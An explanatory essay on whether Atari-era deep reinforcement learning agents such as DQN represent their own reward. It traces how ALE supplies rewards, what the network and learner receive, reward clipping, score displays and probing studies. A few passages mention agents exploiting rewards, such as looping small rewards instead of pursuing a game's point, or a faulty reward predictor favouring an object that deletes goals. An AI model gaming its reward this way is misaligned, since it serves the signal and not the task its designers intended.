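# Why Atari-era deep reinforcement learning agents had no representation of their own reward

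## What it means for a game agent to represent its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, for the result. A training procedure then adjusts the program to do more of whatever tends to bring high rewards. In 2013 a team at DeepMind, an AI company in London, used this method to train a program to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) named the program the deep Q-network, or DQN, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

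Breakout was one of the seven games DQN learned to play. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top, and each broken brick adds to the score. After training on ten million frames, which is days of continuous play, DQN averaged 168 points, compared with 31 for an expert human and about 1 for a program that pressed buttons at random. Nobody had programmed in what a paddle was or that the bricks were there to be broken, so DQN had to learn how to play from the points it scored.

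Whether something inside the trained program represents points, and whether DQN in some sense knows about them and seeks more, depends on which part of the program one has in mind and on what "represents" means. The question also matters outside Atari research. Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", about whether AI systems trained with reward would come to pursue reward itself, relied on a particular picture of how such agents work.

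### Observations, actions, rewards

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the program gets an observation, which in Atari is usually the picture on the screen, and picks an action, such as pushing the joystick left. One step later a reward arrives along with the next observation. The reward is a single number. In most games it is zero most of the time, and it can be negative, as in Pong, where losing a point gives -1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and it can be anything from a small lookup table to a large neural network.

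The goal of training is a policy that collects a lot of reward over time, which is different from grabbing the biggest reward available right now. The usual way to write this down is the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The agent receives a reward at each step, but it never receives the return, because most of the return depends on future rewards. A program that uses the return has to estimate it.

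Researchers usually drop the discount when they report how well an agent plays. The main measure in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) is the score for an episode (one game from start to finish), which is the undiscounted sum of its rewards. DQN's score of 168 is also an undiscounted sum, though DQN trained on discounted returns.

### Where an Atari reward comes from

An Atari cartridge has no reward output because its makers designed it for a person watching a television. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced ALE, software that supplies a reward signal. DQN and most of its successors trained on ALE.

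ALE is built on Stella, an emulator that runs Atari 2600 games on a modern computer. The console came out in 1977 and had 128 bytes of working memory. At each step, the emulator takes one of 18 joystick actions, moves the game forward, and returns the screen (160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours), the contents of the memory, or both. ALE turns the game into a reinforcement learning problem by working out the player's score and whether the game is over.

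According to *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014), a programmer has to write that layer separately for each game, because the code must extract the score from the game's memory and recognise what ends an episode. The reward is then typically the difference in score between one frame and the next. If breaking a brick in Breakout raises the score from 31 to 35, the reward for that step is 4, and if nothing breaks it is 0. Bricks differ in value by colour (see the *Breakout* page from Farama, the non-profit foundation that maintains ALE), but DQN's training code counted every positive reward as 1.

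The digits that the player sees and the reward that the training program gets both come from the same few bytes of memory, but they reach them separately, so the program does not get the reward from the screen. In the main programming interface described in the *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2018), the command that carries out an action returns the reward, and another command fetches the screen.

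ALE also has an older interface that passes lines of text, which makes the separation between screen and reward easy to see. At the start, the player program sends a string of ones and zeros to choose what it will get at every step: the screen, the memory, the information about the episode, or any mix of these. If it requests all three without compression, each line from ALE holds 256 characters of memory, 67,200 characters of screen, and two whole numbers, which give whether the game has ended and the latest reward. The manual's sample line ends in "0,1", for a game still going and a reward of 1. A program could request the screen without those last two numbers and still have everything it needed to press buttons.

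The reward is also the only thing in this setup that defines good play. Breakout does not serve the ball until the player presses fire, so a program that does nothing gets zero reward forever. In Tennis, where losing a point gives negative reward, Bellemare and colleagues found that the best of their simple baseline policies did nothing, and that it outperformed the programs that learned. They had to let ALE end games after a fixed number of frames, partly because a Tennis player can make a match last indefinitely by never serving. In other games, an agent can raise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring what a human would call the point of the game.

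### The network and the learner

Textbooks usually draw reinforcement learning as two boxes, one for the agent and one for the environment, which here is the Atari game. An arrow for the action runs from the agent to the environment, and arrows for the observation and the reward run back. In this diagram, the agent receives the reward. Mnih and colleagues likewise write that their agent observes an image from the emulator and that "in addition it receives a reward".

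But the agent's box has two quite different things in it.

DQN uses a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in four recent screens, shrunk and converted to grey, and outputs one number for each action available in the game. In Breakout, it outputs four numbers, one each for do nothing, fire, right and left. Each number is a Q-value, an estimate of the return that would follow from that action. Most of the time the program takes the action with the highest Q-value.

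The other part of the program is the learner, the code that records past play, checks the network's estimates against the rewards that came in, and adjusts the network's weights to improve those estimates. It stores each reward as a number next to the screens and the action it belongs to. If the whole program is the agent, then the agent represents its reward explicitly, but the network, which picks the moves, has no input for that number.

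Even in the formal setup, Mnih and colleagues define the situation that a strategy responds to as the sequence of images and actions up to the present image. The agent receives a reward at every step, but the sequence doesn't include these rewards. The working version of DQN also drops the past actions and keeps only the last four screens.

Part of the confusion comes from using "network" for both the network itself and the process that trains it. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) says in its introduction that "the network" learned from "the video input, the reward and terminal signals", but its abstract says that the same model's "input is raw pixels". Both descriptions are accurate, because the first is about what was used in training and the second is about what the network receives when it chooses a move. A reader who confuses the two will think that the network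 receives its score as input.

If we freeze the weights of a fully trained DQN and stop sending it the reward, it will play Breakout exactly as before, because the reward was never an input to the computation that turns the screen into joystick actions. But if we remove the reward before training starts, the network has nothing to learn from and never gets better at the game. Reward shapes the weights during training but plays no direct part in how the trained network chooses its actions.

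The difference between learning from a reward and perceiving it is easy to miss in animals. A rat that presses a lever for a food pellet also sees, smells and tastes the pellet, so it perceives what shapes its habits. DQN has no equivalent of the taste. The closest candidate is the score on the Breakout screen, which would still be visible if the reward signal were cut. The agent's design alone doesn't show whether those digits could be useful to the network, or whether trained networks used them.

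### Three senses of "represent"

The word "represent" is as ambiguous as "agent". Someone who asks whether a game-playing network represents its reward might mean any of three things.

In one sense, a network represents reward if it receives the reward as an input before it acts. Suppose a game has two identical buttons, only one of which gives a reward. The rewarding button changes from game to game, and nothing on the screen shows which one it is. A network that receives its last action and last reward along with the screen image can press left, get a reward of 0, and press right from then on, without any change to its weights. A network that receives only the image cannot do this, because the image looks the same whether or not the button gave a reward.

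This sense is the easiest to check, because one can read the code and list the inputs, but there are borderline cases. Bellemare and colleagues tested some learning programs that took the console's 1,024 bits of memory as input instead of the screen. That memory contains the score, but a single snapshot of it does not contain the reward, which is the change in score.

A network can also contain an estimate of future reward. DQN does this by design, since its outputs are estimates of the return. Suppose the ball in Breakout is dropping towards the left of the screen. The Q-value might be 5 for "left" and 4 for "right", and the gap reflects the bricks the player would fail to break by missing the ball.

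A prediction of the return is less specific than a prediction of the next reward, because a Q-value of 5 could mean five bricks about to break or a larger number further off. A system can also predict something without having any concept of it. A barometer's needle drops before a storm, but the barometer has no concept of storms. There is disagreement about how much DQN's predictions of return should count toward representing reward.

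**A concept of reward.** In the most demanding sense, an agent represents its reward if it has a concept of reward as a signal that something produces and that could be sought for its own sake. For example, a woman might play Breakout for money, earning a coin each time a mechanical counter next to the machine clicks to register a broken brick. She understands that the counter is a device that could jam, so that she broke bricks for nothing, or click because someone knocked it. If she cares only about the coins, she may well start knocking it. To think of doing this, she has to understand that the brick breaking and the counter clicking are separate events, and that the first normally causes the second.

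For a program running on ALE, the counterpart would be some notion that a score exists apart from the bricks, that the reward is calculated from that score, and that there might be other ways to raise it. Listing a network's inputs and outputs cannot show whether it has anything like this. Finding out requires either tests where the reward signal and the task call for different behaviour, to see which one the network follows, or direct examination of its internal computations.

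A network can have any one of these without the others. DQN predicts the return but gets no reward as input. The network in the two-button game does get the reward as input, but all it needs is the rule "switch after a 0", which involves no idea of where the 0 came from. Someone who has read the rules of Breakout but never played it has a concept of its points without having received any. The claim that an agent "has no representation of reward" is therefore hard to assess until it is clear which sense is meant, and whether the claim is about the network or the whole program.

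"Atari-era" refers loosely to the deep reinforcement learning agents of about 2013 to 2020, when Atari games were a standard benchmark for the field. DQN is the best known, but the designs varied. Some networks received the last reward as an input, and some agents trained a separate part to predict the next one. Most of these agents, including DQN, started with random weights. They had no earlier training on text or anything else in which the idea of a reward might have come up, so any notion of reward in their networks had to come from playing the game.

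## How reward reached a DQN, step by step

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), described a larger DQN that learned 49 games, with a fresh network for each. The details here come from this version, which works much like the 2013 one. DeepMind also released the source code as *DQN 3.0*, so anyone can trace the reward through it line by line.

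### One step of play

At each step, the program shrinks the screen image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks it with the three images before it. The resulting 28,224 numbers (84 × 84 × 4) are the network's entire input.

The four stacked screens pass through three layers that detect local patterns, then through a layer of 512 units, and the network outputs one Q-value for each action. Some earlier networks also took the action as an input, so they had to be run once per action. Mnih and colleagues instead gave each action its own output, so that "only the state representation is an input to the neural network". The state representation is the stack of four screens.

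The program then picks an action, usually the one with the highest Q-value. Sometimes it picks a random one instead, because otherwise it would never try moves that currently have low Q-values. The share of random moves starts at 100%, falls to 10% over the first million frames, and stays there for the rest of training.

The emulator repeats the chosen action for four frames and returns a new screen and a reward. In *DQN 3.0*, a function named "perceive" takes in the reward, the screen and a flag for whether the game has ended. The screen goes into a short running list of recent screens, from which the program builds the network's next input. The program keeps similar lists of recent actions and game endings, but not of recent rewards.

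The reward goes into the replay memory, a log of past play that the learner uses for training. Each record in the log holds five things:

- s, the situation (four stacked screens)
- a, the action the program took
- r, the reward that followed
- s′, the situation that came next
- a flag for whether the game ended there

The memory holds a million records and overwrites the oldest when it is full. The released code stores the rewards in a separate array from the screens.

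The program stores the latest record, picks its next action, and only then learns, so the reward for one move can't influence the next. The learner runs on one step in four, and each time it draws 32 records at random from the whole memory. On average it draws a given record about eight times before the program overwrites it, at moments scattered over a million steps, or about 18 hours of game time. A person who breaks a brick hears the beep at once, but the reward for that brick may not affect DQN's weights for hours.

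### Where r enters the learning

For each of the 32 records, the learner works out a target, which is what the network's estimate should have been in light of what happened next:

y = r + γ × max Q⁻(s′, a′)

Here r is the stored reward and γ is the discount, 0.99. Q⁻(s′, a′) is the value of taking action a′ in the next situation s′, and "max" means the largest value over all available actions. The minus sign marks an older copy of the network, kept for this purpose. If the game ended at that step, there is no next situation and the target is just r.

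The formula is based on the fact that the return from now on equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step on. The reward is in the record, but the later return isn't, so the learner uses the network's own estimate of it. In most games, most rewards are zero, so nearly all of the target comes from that estimate.

The older copy is there to keep training stable. An update that raises the value of one situation often raises the value of the next one too, because the two screens look almost alike. If the same network supplied both the estimate and the target, each update could push the target further away, and the values could diverge. In *DQN 3.0* the program refreshes the copy every 10,000 steps, so the target stays fixed in between.

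The learner then compares the target with Q(s, a), the network's current value for the action it took, and squares the difference:

loss = (y − Q(s, a))²

It adjusts the weights to make this loss smaller. Leaving aside some rescaling that the training method does for each weight, the rule is:

change in a weight = step size × (y − Q(s, a)) × (how much Q(s, a) rises when that weight rises)

The reward r appears only in y, where the learner adds it to a forecast. The learner then subtracts the network's estimate from y to get the error, and only this single number reaches the weights. The update raises the estimate if the error is positive and lowers it if the error is negative. The learner runs s through the network and s′ through the older copy, so r is never an input to the network, even in training.

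*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) describes an independent implementation of this design. This version averaged 339 points in Breakout, against 401 for DeepMind's, and did slightly better than DeepMind's in Pong and Seaquest.

### A brick worth 7 and a brick worth 1

Before storing a reward, the program clips it. Any gain becomes 1, any loss becomes −1, and zero stays zero. Scores differ enormously between games, so without clipping, a step size that suited Pong, where a point is worth 1, would be far too large for a game that awards hundreds of points at a time. Mnih and colleagues noted in 2013 that clipping prevents the agent from telling rewards of different sizes apart.

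In Breakout, a top-row brick adds 7 to the game score and a bottom-row brick adds 1. Suppose the network's value for the action it took was 2.00, and its highest value for any action in the next situation is 1.60. Unless the ball was lost, the estimated part of the target is then 0.99 × 1.60 = 1.584, regardless of which brick, if any, was hit.

| What happened | Change in score | r after clipping | Target | Error |
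|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-row brick broke | 7 | 1 | 2.584 | +0.584 |
| Bottom-row brick broke | 1 | 1 | 2.584 | +0.584 |
| Nothing broke | 0 | 0 | 1.584 | −0.416 |
| Ball lost, and a life with it | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 |

Although the two bricks are worth different points, they give the same target and the same error, so they change the weights in the same way. Without clipping, the target for the top-row brick would have been 8.584 and the error 6.584.

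The network therefore learns to estimate a discounted count of scoring events rather than a discounted number of points. Two bottom-row bricks broken on successive steps add 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 to this count, and a single top-row brick adds 1, although the top-row brick scores more than three times as many points as the other two combined. This does little harm in Breakout, because breaking lots of bricks is a good way to score. It could matter more in a game where one rare event is worth more than many common ones.

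In the third row of the table, whether r is 1 or 0 decides whether the network's estimate goes up or down, with everything else the same. But r is not a separate quantity in the target. A target of 2.584 could also come from a step with no reward, followed by a situation worth 2.61, since 0.99 × 2.61 is about 2.584. The learner would then make the same change to the weights.

The last row involves the number of lives left, which the emulator sends to the training program in games that have lives. The program treats a lost life as if the game had ended, so the target drops to r, which is 0. It also limits every error to between −1 and 1, so the −2.00 counts as −1. Roderick and colleagues trained their version with and without the lost-life rule. With it, the Breakout scores rose much faster early on, and the Seaquest agent did better throughout. So part of what the network learned about avoiding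 death came from the life counter and not from the score.

### Playing with the reward switched off

*DQN 3.0* pauses training every 250,000 steps to test the agent for 125,000 steps, with the weights fixed and a random move chosen 5% of the time. These tests use the same "perceive" function as training, with a testing switch turned on. The function still receives the reward and clips it, but skips the lines that store the record and do the learning, so the clipped reward is discarded.

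So replacing every reward with 0 or a random number during a test would not change any of the agent's moves, provided that its randomly chosen moves came out the same.

If the reward were turned off while the learner was still running, every new record would hold r = 0. The target in the example would be 1.584 even when a brick broke, so the learner would lower the estimate instead of raising it. As the old records dropped out of the memory, the estimates would sink towards zero, the only value consistent with a game that never gives a reward. The network's play would get much worse through many small changes to its weights, without the network ever representing the fact that the rewards had stopped.

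The test games do have one lasting effect. The program adds up the real, unclipped rewards from each test and saves a copy of the network if the average is a new record. Researchers report the best saved network, since DQN's play can get worse with more training. Roderick and colleagues describe a Breakout agent that averages over 400 points and then, after another large batch of learning, only around 200. Choosing between saved networks is the only way the difference between a 7-point brick and a 1-point brick can affect the reported network, and it doesn't change what any network has learned.

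### Methods that adjust the policy directly

DQN's network outputs values, and the program derives its moves from them. Policy-gradient methods, the other main family from the period, train a network that outputs a probability for each action. The best known are REINFORCE (1992), A3C and PPO. They use the reward slightly differently, but it enters at the same stage.

In REINFORCE, the simplest, the program plays for a while with fixed weights and notes the return G that followed each action. Then it updates the weights:

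change in a weight = step size × G × (how much log π(a|s) rises when that weight rises)

π(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and "log" is the natural logarithm. The last factor depends only on the network and gives the direction to move each weight to make that action more likely. G sets how far to move each weight.

Suppose a Breakout network gives each of its four actions a probability of 0.25 and picks left. For simplicity, suppose also that the learner adjusts only the four numbers that the network turns into probabilities, with a step size of 0.1. A return of 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a return of 2 raises the probability of left to about 0.29, and a return of 4 raises it to about 0.33.

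A3C and PPO add a second output, the critic, which predicts the return. They replace G with the return minus this prediction, usually in a more elaborate form. If the critic predicted 3 and the return was 2, the difference is −1 and the action becomes less likely, even though it brought in some reward. PPO also limits how far the probabilities can move in one round of updates. In all of these methods, the standard network for Atari picks its moves from the screen alone, as DQN's does.

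Sam Ringer made this point about reinforcement learning in general in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, which describes reward as "the mechanism by which we select parameters". A commenter objected that this is too simple for methods with a critic, because the critic trains directly on rewards and so part of the agent does "see" them. Ringer accepted that his description doesn't fit every kind of reinforcement learning, but replied that the policy network in PPO still only observes its surroundings and acts.

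Another reader pointed out that the policy and the critic often share most of their weights, so training the critic on reward also changes the layers the policy uses. I think that would be the better objection if the question were whether the network carries any information about reward.

Such a network may well carry some, but sharing weights doesn't add an input, and the reward for the last move still doesn't affect play until the next update.

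Evolution strategies, another way of training Atari agents, use even less of the reward. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) took a network almost identical to DQN's, with about 1.7 million weights, and made 798 copies with small random changes. Each copy played one episode. The program then ranked the copies by score and moved the weights towards a weighted average of the best 50. This method uses only the total reward from each episode, and only for ranking, so it doesn't use rewards or returns for individual actions.

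### "The pixels and the game score"

Descriptions of DQN often give a different impression. The abstract of Mnih and colleagues' 2015 paper describes the agent as "receiving only the pixels and the game score as inputs", and DeepMind's announcement used similar words. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) listed the screen pixels, the available actions and the game score as the input, and asked readers to imagine learning Breakout with only the pixels, the paddle control and the score.

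For the program as a whole, this is nearly right. The emulator gives it both pixels and score changes, and it needs both to learn. The abstract also emphasized how little the program started with. Unlike rival methods, DQN didn't use features that people had designed for Atari games, such as treating each colour on the screen as a separate channel. But "only" is slightly too strong, because the program also used the life counter, which the same paper lists among its prior knowledge.

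The description is false for the network, whose input is only the 28,224 numbers from the screens, with no additional number for the score. The methods section of the 2015 paper describes this clearly, but many people read only the abstract.

Later authors have repeated the wording, sometimes in a stronger form. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that an Atari agent's inputs include the raw pixels "as well as the reward signal", although in their own method the network gets only the screens and the learner gets only the total reward for each episode. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the network as trained "directly from pixel inputs" and "a scalar score", which is a reasonable description of training but easy to misread.

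The learner, not the network, receives the change in game score from the emulator. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) mistakenly writes that "the neural network only processed the pixels and the game score", and that the network "receives the change in game score as a number" from the emulator. Plaat also conflates the program's clipping of rewards to −1, 0 or 1 with its separate cap on the size of the error. A few lines later the book correctly gives the network's input as the last four frames.

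The mistake matters because it changes what one would expect a trained network to do. A network that received the change in score as input could respond to a reward during play, like the one in the two-button game. Some later agents had such an input, but DQN's network could respond this way only if the reward appeared in the picture.

Mnih and colleagues also write that their agent had only the inputs a human player would have. With respect to reward, the network is closer to the human than the whole program is. The professional tester compared with DQN played with the sound off and received no separate reward signal, so the only way to follow the score was to read it on the screen.

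## What the score on the screen could tell the network

During play, the score on the screen was the only thing in DQN's input that resembled a count of its rewards. But the network received a shrunken and altered copy of the screen that the professional tester saw, and the score differed from the reward that DQN trained on.

### How much of the digits survived

In the 2013 version, the program turned each frame (210 pixels high and 160 wide) grey, shrank it to 110 by 84, and cut out an 84 by 84 region that Mnih and colleagues describe as roughly the playing area. They cropped the frame because their graphics-card code accepted only square pictures, not to hide the score. The crop removed 26 of the 110 rows, equivalent to about 50 of the original 210. Breakout and Seaquest print the score along the top edge, outside the playing area, so the crop probably removed most or all of it.

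Other Atari agents lost the score in the same accidental way. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019), which examined agents for Pong, BeamRider and Seaquest, mentions that preprocessing removes the visible score in most games as a side effect. It adds that the agent still gets the reward "implicitly through the environment", but only the learning algorithm receives that reward, not the network.

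The 2015 version keeps the whole frame instead of cropping it. Some Atari games draw certain objects only on every other frame, so the program first combines each frame with the one before it, keeping the brighter value of each pixel. Then it converts the result to grey and scales it to 84 by 84 pixels. The score stays in the picture, but it becomes 2.5 times shorter and 1.9 times narrower.

Suppose a digit is 12 pixels wide and 10 tall, built from five horizontal bands, each 2 pixels tall. Scaling shrinks it to about 6 pixels wide and 4 tall, so neighbouring bands blur together. In this style, a 0 and an 8 differ only in the middle bar. If each new pixel averages the area it covers, the bar becomes two rows, each about two pixels wide and at 40% of the original brightness. The difference between a 0 and an 8 is then roughly four dim pixels out of the 7,056 in the frame.

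Even so, a network could probably have learned to read the digits if its training had encouraged it. The ball in Breakout is smaller than a digit, and DQN could hardly have played so well without tracking it. Each filter in the network's first layer covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, enough for a whole digit of this size, and the score always appears in the same place.

The stack of four screens also covers only a fifth of a second. The program picks an action on every fourth frame, and the game runs at 60 frames a second, so the oldest and newest screens are 12 frames apart. If the score goes from 31 to 35, both numbers are in the stack for at most three decisions. After that, only 35 remains, and the network has no memory of when the last points arrived.

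### A running total of the past

Even if the network could read the digits perfectly, they would be a poor substitute for the reward. The reward is the change in score, but the screen shows the total, so the network would have to subtract the score on one screen in its stack from the score on a later one.

Subtracting the previous on-screen score from the current one would also give the wrong reward. In Seaquest, an enemy submarine or shark is worth 20 points at first and up to 90 later, and a rescued diver is worth from 50 to 1,000, according to the documentation of Gym, a software library of reinforcement learning environments. The displayed score goes up by these amounts, but the learner clips each one to 1.

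A bigger problem is that the digits show points already scored, while the network has to predict future ones. Suppose the display in Breakout reads 31 and the ball is about to hit a brick worth 4. When the network estimates the return for moving left, the 31 in its input doesn't indicate that 4 points are coming. Once the display reads 35, those points are no longer part of the return the network has to estimate. If the ball, paddle and bricks are in the same places, whether the display reads 31 or 331 makes no difference to the next few seconds.

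In some games, the score does help predict what comes next. In *Seaquest*, the player gets an extra submarine for every 10,000 points, according to the Farama Foundation's page on the game, so a score of 9,990 means an extra submarine is close. But the 2013 DQN averaged only 1,705 points in *Seaquest*. Even for a stronger agent trained like the 2015 DQN, the extra submarine would add nothing to the targets, because the training program treats a lost life as the end of the game, and any reward earned with a spare submarine comes after that.

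The total can also roughly indicate how far the game has progressed. In Breakout, a high score usually means few bricks are left, which affects the return. But the bricks are also on the screen, so the digits add little information.

Training gives the digits no special role. If a programmer painted a black box over the score, ALE would still give the same r for the same moves. Like any other part of the picture, the digits can affect the weights only by helping the network estimate the return.

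A designer who wants a player to know about its reward can put the reward in the input. *AtariBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, on Atari games. When a model's move changes the score, the test program adds a line of text such as "You received a positive score!" The line leaves out the number of points, so it carries about as much information as DQN's clipped reward, but the model receives the message before choosing its next move.

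### A network that relied on the score

In one experiment, a network relied heavily on the score display, but it was trained to recognise rewards, not to play. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) examined what such networks base their answers on. For Atari, the researchers collected play from an expert policy and trained a network to output 1 if the latest step had scored a point and 0 otherwise. The input had the same form as the 2015 DQN's, but the newest screen was taken after the move, so the network could see the result, whereas DQN has to estimate what a move will bring before making it.

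Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps to find out which parts of the picture mattered. A saliency map is a copy of the input image coloured by how strongly each part affects the network's output. For small, simple images they used gradient saliency, which uses calculus to work out how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For Atari they used occlusion maps, which suit objects that cover a whole patch of pixels. To make one, a program blurs a small region of the screen, records how much the output changes, and repeats this across the whole picture.

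In Breakout, the ball usually affected the output most. This makes sense because a brick is about to break only when the ball is near the wall and moving towards it. In Seaquest, the score display affected the output most consistently.

The reason was that Seaquest updates the displayed score at once, while Breakout updates it one step late. In Seaquest, the new digits are already on the newest screen when the network has to decide whether a point was scored. By the time the digits change in Breakout, the correct answer for that step is usually 0 again, so the change is useless for the task. The Seaquest network only had to detect that some pixels at the top of the screen had changed, without knowing what any digit meant.

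The Seaquest network used the same 84 by 84 pictures as the 2015 DQN, so at least changes in the score survive the shrinking well enough for a network to use them.

Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from the screen and ran the same networks again. The Breakout network's outputs stayed the same, with 0 and 1 at the right moments, but the Seaquest network's outputs became much noisier.

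They also trained new players with PPO for ten million steps, some on the game's true reward and some on the reward predicted by these networks. They did this with and without the score on the screen, and measured the true return in every case:

| Game and screen | Trained on true reward | Trained on predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
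| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

The Seaquest player trained on the noisy predictions still reached 540 points, far above the roughly 110 that random play gets. Michaud and colleagues concluded that a saliency map can show which features a reward predictor depends on, but not whether a player trained on its predictions will do badly without them. Some large changes in predicted reward have no effect on behaviour. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same.

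The drop in true reward is more surprising, because removing the digits changes neither the game nor how true reward is calculated. Without the digits, the players did 28% worse in Breakout and 47% worse in Seaquest. This suggests that the players, or the critics that helped to train them, got something useful from the digits. But the table gives only one figure for each case and no measure of variation, and scores in these games can change a lot from one batch of learning to the next, as Roderick and colleagues saw in Breakout.

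Changes in the predicted rewards don't explain the drops either. In Breakout, removing the score left the predictor's outputs unchanged, but the player trained on them did 37% worse. In Seaquest, where the outputs became noisy, the player did only 24% worse. I would not conclude from this table alone that the players were reading the score.

### Shortcuts, and why researchers blank out the score

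A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how a network can predict reward accurately without having learned what the reward is for. Michaud and colleagues built a small grid world, drawn as an 11 by 11 picture, where the agent got a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. In each episode, the goal appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The network received the pictures from before and after each move.

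Its predictions were accurate but, according to the saliency maps, depended almost entirely on the picture after the move. Checking whether the agent had covered the goal should have required the earlier picture too, since the goal is visible there. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if it wasn't.

They tested the guess with pictures that would never come up in the game. When they erased the goal, the network output almost 1, even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they put goals in both corners and moved the agent onto one of them, the output was close to 0 because the other goal was still visible. With many goals on the screen, the output was negative.

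Players trained on the rule's faulty predictions still did almost exactly as well as players trained on the true reward, even in a version of the world with two goals. But Michaud and colleagues point out that if the world contained an object that deleted all the goals, the predicted reward would favour going to that object, and the player would earn nothing.

The Seaquest network's use of the score is a similar shortcut, because it gives the right answer without requiring the network to learn anything about sharks, torpedoes or divers. Michaud and colleagues therefore advise removing the score display from Atari games when testing methods that learn a reward function.

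Some researchers had already been hiding the score from their networks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained a network to predict reward from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They covered the score with a black box in all seven of their Atari games, because a network could in theory use it to "trivially infer the reward". They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) also covered the score in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Neither team told the agent when it had lost a life or a game had ended. Christiano and colleagues explained that such signals reveal information about the task even when the reward is hidden.

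The worry in both cases was about the network that predicted the reward. The score digits are much less useful to a network that chooses moves, because it has to act before they change.

### Looking for the score inside a network

Saliency maps show which parts of the input affect a network's output. A network can also carry information that has little effect on its output, and researchers look for this with linear probes. They freeze the network, run many screens through it, and record one layer's activity for each screen as a list of numbers. Then they train a simple classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict some fact about the game. If the classifier does well, the information is present in a form that is easy to extract.

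Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used probes to compare ways of training a network on game screens without any reward. They used the annotated code of 22 Atari games to work out what different bytes of the console's memory held, and labelled 308 quantities, such as the position of the ball or the number of lives. One category, with 49 of these quantities, covered the score, the clock, the lives and other displays. For each quantity, they trained a probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others.

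They measured the probes with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier either misses cases or raises false alarms. These are the averages for the display category, on frames from a player that pressed buttons at random:

| Network that the probe read | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | 0.13 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.58 |
| Variational autoencoder, trained to compress and redraw the screen | 0.54 |
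| Trained to predict the next screen | 0.76 |
| CPC, trained to match screens with later ones | 0.83 |
| ST-DIM, Anand and colleagues' own method | 0.87 |
| Trained on the correct answers | 0.91 |

The second row is the most useful for understanding DQN. The probe could read the displays fairly well even from an untrained network, because random weights scramble the picture without destroying most of the information in it, and the displays are large and stay in one place. For small moving objects such as balls and missiles, the same untrained network scored only 0.19. So finding the score in a game-playing network with a probe doesn't show that the network learned to represent the score or that it uses it.

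None of the networks in this table learned from reward. In an appendix, Anand and colleagues also probed the networks of players that did. They had trained a separate player for each game, using PPO for 50 million steps. On frames from these players' own games, the average F1 score across all the quantities was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network and 0.11 for guessing. The trained players' networks scored 0.23 in Breakout and 0.50 in Seaquest, while the untrained network scored 0.34 and 0.64. Tennis was the only game where the trained player's network beat the untrained one.

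These results suggest that learning from reward made information about the game harder to read from the networks. That is plausible, since a network trained only to choose moves and estimate returns can discard whatever doesn't help. But Anand and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they report them for the trained players only by game. Because they don't separate the displays from everything else, the appendix can't show whether the score in particular became harder to read.

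Their setup also preserved the score digits better than DQN's, because it used full frames of 210 by 160 pixels and didn't shrink them. But it used one frame at a time, so a probe could find the total score and not a change in it.

### Giving the network the console's memory

Other agents avoided the problem of blurry digits by using the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of the screen. Those bytes include the score. *OCAtari* (2023), a tool for extracting the objects in Atari games, includes the score among them for Breakout and Seaquest. The Farama Foundation still offers the 128 bytes as an alternative to the screen.

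A network that takes this memory as input receives the exact score in the same place every time, but the score is no more useful for forecasting than it was on the screen.

The simple learning programs that Bellemare and colleagues ran on the memory did no better than the ones that used the screen. Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016), in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, repeated the idea with DQN's learning method. They kept the 2013 design but replaced the network with one that took the 128 bytes, using either two or four hidden layers of 128 units. They gave it only the memory from the last frame of each move. These are the average scores from each network's best test period, with Bellemare and colleagues' earlier results for comparison, though those come from a different test procedure:

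| Input and method | Breakout | Seaquest | Bowling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, 2013 DQN network | 213 | 1,808 | 54 |
| Memory, two hidden layers | 100 | 1,360 | 58 |
| Memory, four hidden layers | 178 | 2,680 | 66 |
| Memory, Bellemare and colleagues | 4 | 594 | 29 |

The larger memory network beat the screen network in Seaquest but did worse in Breakout. If exact access to the score helped a lot, we would expect the memory network to have a more consistent advantage. The comparison doesn't test this cleanly, because the memory also holds the exact positions of objects and much other information that a player could use.

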